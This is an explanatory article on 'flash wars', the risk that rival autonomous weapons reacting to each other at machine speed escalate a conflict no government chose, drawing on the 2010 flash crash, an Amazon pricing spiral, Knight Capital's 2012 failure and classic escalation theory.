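# Flash wars: how weapons acting at machine speed could escalate a conflict nobody chose

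## What a flash war would be and where the idea came from

A flash war is a war, or a sudden escalation of one, that opposing automated systems cause by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another worsened a fall that took nearly 10 per cent off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. No known war has begun this way. The idea is a warning about what could happen as armed forces let machines make more of their firing decisions and send them to patrol the same waters and airspace as a rival's machines.

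In a simple case, two navies keep uncrewed boats in a disputed strait, and both have given the boats standing permission to defend themselves. One boat's software mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attack, and the boat fires. The boat under fire shoots back, nearby boats join in, and each new shot can trigger more fire from the other side. If an officer ashore needs two minutes to make sense of the first report, the fight may by then be over or have spread to the next strait.

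The defining feature of a flash war is an exchange between machines on opposite sides, and several events that resemble a flash war lack it. A war that a government chooses and then lets machines fight at enormous speed is not a flash war, because somebody decided on it. Writers sometimes stretch the term to cover wars that people chose. Walker and Wiley (2018), two American officers, opened an article with an invented "flash war" of May 2024, in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange and millions die in under two hours. Neither side in the story fields fully autonomous weapons. The danger is that the leaders, hurried and confused, give the order with little time and little information.

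A weapon can also misfire without escalating a conflict. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the operators quickly regained control and the losses did not change the course of the war. No enemy system fired back. A nuclear false alarm differs from both a misfire and a flash war. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Had he believed it, a nuclear war could have followed, but no American machine would have played any part in starting it.

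### Loops and kinds of escalation

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Specialists classify the human role by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop". With a person in the loop, the weapon waits for approval before each attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks unless that person stops it. With people out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time.

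Whether a supervisor is "on" or "out of" the loop depends on how much time they have to intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early and influential case against autonomous weapons, counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. Scharre reaches a similar conclusion using what he calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. Damage potential rises with the hazard of the task and the delay between failure and correction, including the time a supervisor needs to notice the failure. A faster weapon can therefore leave its supervisor out of the loop even if nobody changes the rules or removes the stop button.

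The loop resembles a model of combat by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). A combatant who completes the cycle faster than the enemy keeps changing the situation before the enemy has finished responding. Much of the appeal of military automation comes from this idea.

Escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, comes in three kinds:

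- Deliberate escalation: a leader orders an act knowing that the other side will see it as a step up.
- Inadvertent escalation: a leader orders an act without expecting the other side to see it that way.
- Accidental escalation: the act that raises the level of conflict is one that nobody in authority ordered, such as a mistaken shot.

A flash war would start by accident, but it could happen even if every machine did exactly what its programmers wrote. The two sides' instructions could together lead to a battle that neither government wanted.

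### From the flash crash to the flash war

An early use of the phrase came in April 2015, as diplomats gathered at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. In *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, published in Defense One, Velez-Green (2015) warned that such weapons could start a "flash war" rather than a flash crash. Velez-Green was a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

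His most useful example is a price spiral on Amazon. In 2011 two booksellers there let software price their copies of a textbook on the genetics of flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, to undercut it slightly. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. Each rule made some commercial sense on its own. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.268 in every round, which at one round a day would take a $100 book past $20 million in under eight weeks. The listing peaked above $23 million. If the product of the two multipliers had been less than one, the same programs would have let the price sink. The runaway growth came from the interaction between the programs, so neither seller could have found it by testing one program alone.

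Velez-Green then applied the same loop to computer networks. Suppose that one country breaks into another's systems to steal information, and that both run defences that trace an intrusion and attack its source. The victim's defences strike back, and the intruder's defences treat that strike as an attack and respond. As the volume of attacks rises, it crosses thresholds that widen the list of permitted targets. People might notice early and still fail to stop it, because whichever side switched off first would be exposed to the other's attacks. Velez-Green noted that hacking back was neither American policy nor easy to do. He did not want to give up autonomous weapons, which he thought had great potential to promote strategic stability, but he wanted a person kept in the loop as a "human circuit breaker".

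Scharre, who had led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave the worry a firmer basis in his 2016 CNAS report. He treated the flash crash as an example of competing systems interacting at high speed. Competitors hide their algorithms from one another, so nobody can test beforehand how the systems will interact, and a rival who works out how a system behaves can exploit it. He wrote that war has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", whereas regulators can halt trading in a market.

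He made the phrase much better known two years later. One part of his book *Army of None* (2018) is titled "Flash War", and in it he asked people in the field about the idea. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of new technologies, worried less about a single rogue machine than about networks of machines. Her example was a pair of autonomous patrols on the India–Pakistan border, each with some permission to escalate in self-defence and each linked to other systems. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, liked the comparison with markets but doubted the conclusion. Trades take microseconds, but a hypersonic missile takes 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, he said, which leaves people time to act. He made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace.

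Tousley's figure favours his argument, since a weapon at Mach 5, the usual threshold for "hypersonic", would cover the distance in roughly twelve minutes, which is still a long time by the standards of a trading floor. But the argument depends on the 700 miles. At the speed he gave, a missile crosses ten miles in about 17 seconds, and rival patrols often work at that range. His objection is therefore strong against a flash war between distant homelands, but much weaker against one that begins between neighbours in a strait.

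By September 2018, Scharre had brought the argument to general readers in *Foreign Policy*. In his essay *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he acknowledged that speed wins battles but warned that accidents at machine speed could send a conflict out of control.

### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

While this warning was taking shape, other writers saw an opportunity in the same machines. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who founded the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, in 2017. By "hyperwar" they meant fighting in which almost all decisions are automated, so that the time between observing and acting shrinks towards zero. Husain and Allen described the result as "the minimization of human decision-making in the vast majority of processes" that war has required. According to MeriTalk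 (2018), a trade publication, the word dates at least to the Second World War, when it meant fighting in several theatres at once, and writers later applied it to the smart bombs, stealth fighters and electronic weapons of the first Gulf War.

Allen and Husain added a prediction that fighting at machine speed would bring a military advantage, and they called for seizing it. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain argued that a small force of drones under AI control could outmanoeuvre a far larger conventional one, because an enemy that made decisions much more slowly could not respond. He feared that the United States would lose its "pole position" and asked why it was not moving faster. Husain knows the field but also has a stake in it, since his company builds such systems. The same theme appeared in military discussions. A report for NATO by a committee that Allen led raised the possibility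 that the next world war would be a hyperwar, and speakers at a defence conference in San Diego in early 2018 concluded that America had to keep pace.

In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, Husain said that too little human control too soon would put safety at risk, and that the choice to begin hostilities rests with people. But he also expected the next war between major powers to open with a salvo of cyberattacks, and said that machines could initiate such salvos. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the opening salvo starts the war and a machine can launch it, then people no longer make the choice to begin, and a hyperwar could start as a flash war.

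The two ideas differ mainly in how many sides they assume are fast. The hopeful one assumes that only one side is fast and wins while the other is still thinking, whereas the frightening one assumes that both are, so the advantage cancels out and neither can easily stop. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, described how the first situation could lead to the second when he asked how America would respond if its competitors adopted machines that made bad decisions but made them faster. A side that responds by speeding up regains its security for a while but loses some of its ability to stop.

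Chinese strategists have their own term, a battlefield "singularity". The usual English source for it is Kania (2017), *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report on Chinese military AI. According to CNAS's (2017) summary of her finding, some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army expect combat to reach a point past which human cognition cannot keep up with its tempo and the speed of decisions. The army's early thinking about AI drew on close study of American defence programmes, as The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* reported in 2017.

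The phrase refers to a threshold without implying that crossing it is good or bad, and Chinese writing on the subject supports both readings. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a survey by the American research organisation CNA, found authors who expect AI to favour whoever moves first and to make pre-emptive strikes easier. Some also think war will become more likely because robots are cheaper than soldiers and using them would mean fewer deaths. That may be a more probable danger than a flash war, but it differs because leaders would be choosing to fight.

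### The argument in five steps

Taken apart, the case for worrying about a flash war is a chain:

1. Rivals let machines fire without fresh approval while those machines operate close to each other.
2. The machines act faster than people can follow and stop.
3. Their reactions to each other produce force that no government ordered.
4. That force draws governments into a war, or into a larger one.
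5. Nothing interrupts the process.

Each step toward a flash war can fail independently of the others. Governments may insist on approving every shot, or keep their machines away from each other. The weapons may be slow enough for a supervisor to step in, as Tousley expected. Two systems may calm each other down, just as two booksellers' prices stop climbing if the product of their multipliers is less than one. A government that loses a few drones may protest and do nothing more. The shooting may also stop because the weapons run out of ammunition or because an admiral telephones to end it.

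The whole sequence is less likely than its most vivid step. If, for illustration, every step had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, an encounter would lead to war about one time in three, and for most encounters 80 per cent is surely far too high. Repeated encounters raise the risk, however. At a risk of one in ten thousand per encounter, two navies that met every day for thirty years would have about a two in three chance of going to war at least once. The steps also share causes. Speed makes it harder both to supervise the machines and to interrupt the exchange, so a single design choice can weaken two safeguards.

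Armed forces have already partly taken the first step. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with air, rocket and missile defences that could fire under human supervision without a person approving each shot. These defences protected bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard, and they targeted objects or vehicles, never people. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Scharre said that such defences go back at least to the 1980s and that militaries have made little use of the automatic modes in actual conflicts. He also said that people still remotely steered most of the tens of thousands of drones on Ukraine's front lines. The clearest exception among attack weapons is Israel's Harpy drone, which predates the war in Ukraine. It searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys one without human approval. Israel has sold it to a handful of countries,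 and China has copied it.

These roles affect whether the chain can start. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile gives the other side's defences nothing to shoot at. Two warships could sit within sight of each other with every automatic mode on, and no exchange would build up unless the software misidentified an aircraft as a missile, as a Patriot battery's did with the Tornado. The chain can start when a weapon fires at the attacker itself and the attacker carries a weapon programmed to do the same. Roff's border patrols would meet that condition. The Harpy meets it only in part, because it attacks without approval, but a radar site that shoots back hits only the drone, not the country that launched it.

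## The 2010 flash crash and how far the comparison reaches

The record of the flash crash is unusually complete because every trade in the market where it began passed through one exchange's computers. The main account is a joint report by the staffs of two American regulators, the SEC, which oversees share trading, and the CFTC, which oversees futures. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reprints the report's executive summary alongside press coverage from the time.

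### The afternoon of 6 May

Before the crash began, investors feared that Greece would default on its debts, and by 2.30 p.m. in New York the Dow had lost about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had also fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2.32 a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to hedge shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale on that scale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The program's flaw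 was that it used heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers, not that it had orders to sell as fast as possible, as Velez-Green's essay in Defense One described it.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 to reduce it. Over the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the market's total volume. Because these trades counted as volume, the fund's program sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall from Chicago to New York.

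The steepest part of the fall lasted about 15 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27. In that time the fast firms traded over 27,000 contracts, roughly half of all trading, as they passed the same positions back and forth. Their combined holding grew by only about 200. Under the 9 per cent rule, that volume would require selling some 2,400 more contracts, about twelve times the net amount those firms had just bought. Standing offers to buy dropped to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 per cent. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds, on sales of about 400 contracts.

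At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard, Stop Logic, halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Trading resumed slightly above the low of 1056, and the price climbed to 1097 within three minutes. In its response to the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) said the pause led to the rally by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account.

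The fund's program kept selling. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2.51, while prices were rising quickly. The big, careless sale was harmful mainly while buyers were absent.

Individual shares had their worst minutes after futures prices had begun to recover. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares used software that paused trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. Staff had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices, and many left the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but could follow only some of their shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

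Sell orders kept arriving, and in some shares the only quotes left were "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post far from the market because they are required to quote a price. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Even large companies' shares fell sharply. According to SEC testimony, Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 per cent and 3M by about 18 per cent.

Two kinds of pause had opposite effects within the same few minutes. The exchange's halt stopped buyers and sellers together, and buyers returned. When dealers paused separately, the market lost buyers while sellers carried on.

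By 3 p.m. most shares were back near sensible prices, and the Dow closed 3.2 per cent down. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 at a price 60 per cent or more away from the security's 2.40 price. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. An investor who had sold Procter & Gamble at a 36 per cent loss did not meet the threshold, so the sale stood.

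### The dispute over cause

The SEC and CFTC staffs concluded that one large automated order can set off extreme price moves in a market already under stress, especially if the program executing it ignores price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, put less weight on the single order. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he said there was "no one culprit" and pointed to the bad news from Europe, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets.

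*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), the most detailed study of high-frequency traders' part in the crash, used records of individual E-mini transactions. It concluded that these traders, whom politicians had been quick to blame, did not trigger the fall but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In a 2014 revision, Kirilenko and colleagues attributed this effect to the fast firms demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else, which moved prices at the expense of slower traders. Kyle (2014) disclosed in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, so their work is not fully independent of the official account.

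In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before it and found that the fast firms' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. This is the most important result for weapons. The firms' programs had not broken down. The same pattern of trading that had gone unnoticed from Monday to Wednesday helped to cause a crash on Thursday, when a very large seller entered the market and there were few buyers.

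A human trader was also manipulating the market. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016. How much his orders added to the fall remains contested.

### Two booksellers and one faulty server

The price war between the two Amazon booksellers contains the feedback and almost nothing else. With the two multipliers combined, a starting price of $35 becomes, after *n* rounds,

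35 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars.

The price doubles roughly every three rounds and passes $23 million after about 56.

One seller, profnath, had an obvious reason to undercut its rival, bordeebook. Michael Eisen, the biologist who spotted the listing when the price was already above $1 million, guessed why bordeebook charged more. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports his explanation that bordeebook probably had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if an order came in. A 27 per cent mark-up would cover the purchase, as long as profnath's price did not depend on bordeebook's.

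The programs changed their prices only once a day, which kept the loop from getting completely out of hand, according to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*. At one round a second, the same 56 rounds would have taken less than a minute. A loop with enough growth per round will run away at any speed, but faster rounds leave people less time to catch it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath noticed on 18 April 2011, when the price was at its peak. One seller could end the spiral alone, at no cost.

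The fund's 9 per cent rule had a similar tipping point. Suppose each contract the program sold led to about 11 contracts of trading as it moved from hand to hand. The program would then sell 9 per cent of 11, or roughly one more contract. With less trading per sale, the effect of the program's own sales on its calculation would fade out, and with more, each sale would call for more than one further sale. This is a simplification, since most of the volume on 6 May came from other traders' business, but it shows why fast firms passing contracts around could make a harmless rule dangerous without anybody rewriting it.

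Knight Capital's failure in 2012 is often discussed alongside these cases, though it had a different cause. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to old code the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers moved the counter this code used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on the old code.

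On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending out trades long after it had filled them. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost over $460 million.

Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up and could not tell where they came from. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which set the old code running on those as well.

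Knight's system would have failed even if no rival's program had reacted to it. In that respect, the failure resembles that of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Knight could also have prevented the failure by checking its own system, whereas no single trading firm could have found all the causes of the flash crash that way. The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have averted Knight's failure, and that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter.

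### Where armed forces differ from traders

Rival navies resemble the firms trading on 6 May 2010 in the ways that made the crash possible. Each side writes its own software and keeps it secret, each gains by reacting first, and each side's machines respond to what the other's do. They are less alike in other ways, and some of those differences make the military case more dangerous while others make it less so.

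The exchange could halt the E-mini because everyone traded it in one place. The halt was built into the exchange, triggered at a preset threshold, and applied to every trader. Even so, it had limits. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. Regulators later added halts for single shares. A disputed strait has no exchange to impose a halt, so each side must decide alone whether to stop, and has less incentive to do so than a trader had. A dealer who switched off on 6 May protected himself and left the damage to others, whereas a fleet that switches off under fire takes the damage itself.

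The absence of a shared venue helps limit how fighting spreads. Arbitrageurs spread the fall in prices to New York within minutes because they could profit from it and every program could read every price. No such profit motive spreads a skirmish from one strait to another. Fighting spreads if armed forces have connected their systems or if commanders put other units on alert, and governments can decide against either.

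Markets also have common rules and an authority that punishes those who break them. The laws of war bind states, but no inspector checks a rival navy's firing software. This puts armed forces at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it seems. By August 2012, an SEC rule requiring brokers to keep controls against runaway orders had been in force for about a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls without asking what would happen if the order router itself went wrong.

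Losses are harder to undo in war than in a market. The exchanges cancelled 20,000 trades in an evening, but a sunk ship can't be restored that way. A government can replace a drone boat or accept payment for it, but it can't reverse deaths. Shares also have some value apart from the day's panic, so investors who thought Procter & Gamble was worth far more than its price could make money by buying it, which pushed the price back up. Fighting has no similar mechanism for restoring calm. Even a government that badly wants calm has to order it, and the other side has to believe that government.

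Hostile intent adds to the danger. Sarao's spoofing shows that people feed false signals to other people's programs even in a regulated market, and an enemy would have stronger motives and no fear of prosecution. Suspicion also changes how people interpret an accident. Officers who see an incoming missile have less reason to think it is a mistake than traders had when they saw absurd prices and wondered whether their data were wrong. But two governments at peace usually have a strong interest in remaining so and can write restraint into their machines' instructions, while a trader has little cause to worry about the health of the whole market.

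Secrecy does the most harm after the event. The regulators interviewed the trading firms, and CME Group searched more than 3 million system messages from a single hour. The regulators still took nearly five months to publish their findings, and researchers were refining the account of who did what seven years later. After a clash at sea, each government would have only its own recordings and perhaps a few hours before it had to respond. Neither could count on knowing whose machine fired first or why.

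Distance and weight limit a physical battle in ways that don't apply to a market. In the five milliseconds of the E-mini's last plunge, a missile at Mach 5 would travel about nine metres. Boats have to turn and aircraft have to close the range. Sending a sell order takes almost no resources, which is how one faulty server could send millions, but a boat can fire only the weapons it carries. Cyberattacks escape most of these limits, so in that respect they are more like trading than physical combat.

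But physical delay helps less if people need minutes to understand what they see. In the flash crash, more than 13 minutes passed between the start of the fund's sale and the halt, slightly longer than a Mach 5 missile would need to cover the 700 miles in Tousley's example. Traders were at their desks throughout. Staff at Knight had 45 minutes and made things worse. Tousley contrasts microsecond trades with 20-minute missile flights, but it would be fairer to compare a whole flight with the whole crash than with a single trade.

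The largest difference is in what the machines can commit their owners to. A trade is binding once it goes through, so the programs' trades on 6 May were themselves the harm, and no board of directors had to approve them. A shot from an uncrewed boat can destroy another boat, but it does not by itself put two countries at war. The crash is good evidence for the third of the five steps, that automated rivals can produce a violent result no owner ordered, but it offers no evidence on the fourth, in which governments treat that result as a reason to fight.

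## Unintended escalation and the incentive to strike first

If an uncrewed boat sinks a rival's boat by mistake, its government can apologise, say nothing or prepare for war. Its choice depends largely on what it expects the other government to do next. Strategists developed most of the theory of such situations between the late 1950s and the early 1990s while thinking about nuclear weapons, and writers on autonomous weapons have drawn heavily on it.

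### Ladders, slopes and chance

The best-known image of escalation is the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. Its 44 rungs lead from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war, and each marks a threshold, so there are many places to stop on the way up. Kahn also counted a wider area of fighting as escalation, which specialists call horizontal escalation. A skirmish that spreads from one strait to the next would qualify even if it grew no fiercer. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, extends the term to shifts in time and into other domains.

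In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, Forrest Morgan and colleagues objected that the image of an escalation ladder fits accidents poorly, because people climb ladders on purpose. They instead compared escalation to crossing the side of a ravine, with the most extreme war at the bottom. Some steps down may help the climber, but a foot can slip, and getting back up is harder than sliding down. They added that accidental de-escalation is practically unheard of.

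In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm. Brinkmanship, in his account, means stepping onto the slope while roped to an adversary. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a country can create a modest risk of a war that neither side wants or fully controls. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared it to rocking a rowing boat. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to drown everyone aboard, but one who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive.

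The risk has to be small, and the adversary has to be able to end it quickly by complying. One of Schelling's examples is a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week of defiance. After a year, the cumulative risk would be about 41 per cent.

The element of chance comes partly from how governments work. Schelling noted that a decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and which adviser is most forceful. Officials also make some decisions on delegated authority, and may not decide as a president would after consulting a cabinet. An autonomous weapon is an extreme case of this delegation, since its programmers may have settled its response months before the crisis.

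When rival countries both patrol with autonomous weapons, they share a risk of unintended war like the one Thomas Schelling described in brinkmanship. In brinkmanship, one side uses that risk to press a demand. Here nobody has demanded anything, so neither side can end the risk by giving way. Michael Carl Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, suggested in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that fear of losing control might still make both governments behave more responsibly. For that to happen, they would have to notice the risk before the shooting started.

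### A stray raid and a misjudged advance

On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers attacked London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. This was accidental escalation because nobody in authority had ordered the attack on London, although the governments did order the raids that followed.

The Korean War was a case of inadvertent escalation. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces expelled the North Korean army from the South and pushed on into the North. American leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, and Chinese leaders had tried to warn them, but too subtly. China sent in its army, and the war went on for more than two years. The advance was deliberate, but the people who ordered it did not understand China's threshold for intervening. Historians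 long placed that threshold at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but later research in Chinese records pointed to the 38th parallel, far to the south.

Threats alone cannot prevent either kind of escalation, since nobody is choosing to escalate. Morgan and colleagues argued that an adversary who might escalate inadvertently must first learn where the threshold is. Preventing accidents depends more on reliable equipment, training and clear rules for opening fire. These aims can conflict with deterrence, because forces kept ready to shoot at once may discourage an attack but also have more chances to shoot by mistake.

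A clash of machines would begin as accidental escalation, like the raid on London, though an earlier inadvertent step might have helped cause it. If two governments put armed boats in the same strait without seeing how their firing rules would combine, they would have misjudged a deliberate act, as the Americans did in Korea. People would probably make a choice in the final stage too, because ministers who believed their country was under attack could order a larger response. Historians disagree about whether an accident alone has ever started a war. The raid on London did not, because Britain and Germany had already been at war for almost a year in August 1940.

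In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the American political scientist Barry Posen examined how a conventional war in Europe could inadvertently become nuclear. NATO would have had ordinary military reasons to attack Soviet air-defence radars and hunt submarines in the Arctic. But some of the submarines carried missiles that Moscow needed for nuclear retaliation, and losing radars would have left it less able to see an attack coming. Facing such attacks, Soviet leaders might have used nuclear weapons for fear of soon losing them.

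Posen identified three causes of this danger. Armed forces tend to prefer offensive operations. Steps one side takes to protect itself can make the other less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. In the confusion of war, leaders may be unable to tell a limited campaign from an attempt to disarm them.

Burgess Laird applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). In his scenario, set around 2030, Russia has invaded the Baltic states and NATO sends drone swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO wants to expel the invaders, but Moscow could conclude that NATO is preparing to attack Russia's nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same networks. The swarms do what NATO intended, so this would be inadvertent escalation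 rather than a flash war.

### When fear makes attack worthwhile

Two governments that want peace can still have a reason to attack each other. Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side feared the other's fear, and whether this could happen between two entirely rational players.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Two governments in a crisis must each decide whether to wait or strike, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show the result for one of the two governments.

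| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Government waits | 0 | −60 |
| Government strikes | −20 | −40 |

Peace is the best result for both. But a government that expects an attack does better to strike as well, because it then loses 40 instead of 60. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will strike. The expected result of each choice is:

- Wait: −60*p*
- Strike: −20(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = −20 − 20*p*

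Striking is better when *p* is above 50 per cent. Now suppose fast autonomous weapons mean that a government struck first loses 100 instead of 60. The expected result of waiting becomes −100*p*, and the threshold falls to 25 per cent. Each government now needs much less evidence of an attack before striking makes sense, even though neither has become more aggressive.

Suppose each government thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that its rival is determined to attack. If the rival is not, there is still a 15 per cent chance that it will attack out of fear. The total chance of an attack is about 28 per cent, which is too low to justify striking first in the original game but high enough in the faster one. Nearly half of that risk comes from the rival's fear. A government that realises its rival is making the same calculation has reason to raise its estimate again.

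More generally, the threshold is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is what a government loses by attacking a rival that would have waited, and *b* is the harm it avoids by striking if the rival strikes too. Crisis stability improves as *a* rises and worsens as *b* rises. If using machines instead of crews cut the loss from a needless attack from 20 to 10, the threshold in the faster game would fall from 25 to about 14 per cent. If the rival could answer with nuclear weapons, raising that loss to 1,000, the threshold would be about 94 per cent.

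The game leaves out that real governments can move their forces out of harm's way, send warnings or negotiate, and that they do not assign neat numbers to national disasters. In most disputes, even 25 per cent is a high estimate of the chance of an imminent attack. The model explains why faster weapons could make a severe crisis more dangerous, but it gives little reason to think they would cause one.

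Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, separated the effects of speed from those of reduced human control in "When Speed Kills" (2019). He examined how each could affect arms races, deterrence and wartime escalation, according to GovAI's talk summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. A flash war needs both speed and reduced control. Speed can make being struck first more damaging even if a person approves every launch, while a slow weapon can still fire without authorisation if human control is reduced.

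### The case that autonomous weapons are destabilising

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the international relations scholar Frank Sauer, gives the fullest version of this argument. Altmann and Sauer, who favoured a ban and belonged to a group that works for arms control on military robots, argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily, that rivals would then compete to make them faster, and that this would make crises less stable.

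They argue that the technology can spread because its parts are ordinary. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large state programme, whereas a drone maker can buy parts on the civilian market. The price of lidar, a laser sensor used in self-driving cars, had recently fallen from at least $10,000 to a few hundred dollars. Software is easy to copy and can be stolen through a network. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

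Having a drone doesn't mean trusting it to fire on its own, however. Altmann and Sauer accepted that crude weapons would fall short of professional military standards. Horowitz (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the difficulty of testing AI has also slowed its adoption by the American armed forces. He argued that armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control. This is a good reason to expect advanced navies to be slow to delegate the decision to fire. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of a government that would accept unreliable weapons because it was losing a war.

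The next premise is an arms race. Altmann and Sauer used a 1985 definition from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Under this definition, a deployment is destabilising if it leads a rival to deploy more weapons, which then leads the first side to add still more. In an earlier, shorter version of their argument, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on “killer robots”*, they asked who would allow a "killer robot gap". Haas compared the possible effect of an autonomous fighter to that of HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made recent rivals almost obsolete. If such a fighter could reliably beat aircraft with pilots, other air forces would find it hard to do without one.

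Countries do not always copy a rival's weapons. Laird predicted in 2020 that Russia, short of money, would respond to American autonomous weapons mainly with nuclear forces and hypersonic missiles. He wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which both armies came to depend on drones, though people still steer most of them. Haas thought a gradual move towards autonomy was most likely, with crewed and uncrewed weapons serving together for decades. He also noted that researchers have become more cautious about claiming that arms races make war more likely. An arms race in drones could therefore waste a lot of money without producing a flash war.

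Altmann and Sauer's argument about crises is closest to the flash-war scenario. They imagined two swarms operating near each other, each able to destroy the other within seconds. Each swarm's software would have to respond to the first sign of attack or risk losing the swarm. Sunlight that looked like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could then start the shooting. They also thought swarms would make deliberate attacks more tempting, because swarms would be cheap, hard to stop and have no crews whose deaths might cause political trouble at home. They accepted that none of these features was radically new by itself, and they did not expect the same escalation against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

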